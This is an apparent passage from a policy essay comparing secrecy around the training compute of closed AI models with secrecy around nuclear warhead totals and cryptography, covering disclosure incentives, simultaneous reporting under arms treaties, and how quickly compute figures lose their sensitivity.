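Secrecy lasted longest where one organization held the information and had no enforceable duty to release it. The training compute of closed models fits this description closely. Physicists in Paris could publish what physicists in New York had agreed to withhold, and academics could reinvent what GCHQ had kept secret, but nobody outside OpenAI can rediscover how many FLOP it used for GPT-5. Its cloud suppliers know part of the answer but have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

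AI methods are more like cryptography, since many groups work on similar ideas and researchers move between them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen algorithms would matter less if existing techniques are enough and progress comes mainly from making models larger. In that case, compute figures would gain strategic value relative to methods, and a company might publish its techniques while withholding details of its hardware. DeepSeek has moved somewhat in that direction, though it still publishes enough for others to estimate its training compute.

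Cryptography stayed open because people trust a cipher more when outsiders have examined how it works. Publishing compute figures mostly lacks this benefit, since customers can judge an AI model by using it. Regulators and forecasters need the figures, but they don't pay for the model, so developers have little commercial reason to publish for them.

The incentive to withhold a figure also depends on whether a rival can respond to it. Britain and France hope that uncertainty about their warheads will deter an attack, while uncertainty about a compute total has no comparable military use. A rival company could still learn from a large total that it needs to order more chips, much as the Soviets learned from the Smyth Report how much industry a bomb required.

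Companies are as reluctant as governments to disclose first. The Pentagon official complained in 2019 that Russia had not reciprocated, and an AI company could make the same complaint about its competitors. Rivals seem to disclose more when all of them must do so at the same time, as under START I. A regulator could require simultaneous disclosure from companies in its jurisdiction, but an American and a Chinese developer would need an agreement between their governments. Such an agreement can fail quickly once relations deteriorate, as happened with New START.

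Some ways of restoring disclosure would be harder for compute figures than for warhead totals. FAS could keep asking for warhead totals because American law lets citizens request government records, and a new administration could reverse the last one's decision. Citizens have no general right to request a private company's records. Outside estimates are also a worse substitute for disclosure of compute, because old figures go out of date faster. A three-year-old warhead total was still almost exactly right in 2023, but the largest training run would grow 125-fold in three years if it kept growing fivefold a year.

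Rapid growth in training compute also makes old figures less sensitive. The Energy Department waited 32 years to release the nuclear stockpile total for 1961, but a compute figure could lose much of its sensitivity within two years. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a record run would by then be a twenty-fifth the size of the new record. Rivals could still learn something from the old figure about how efficient the company had been, but little about the size of its next run.
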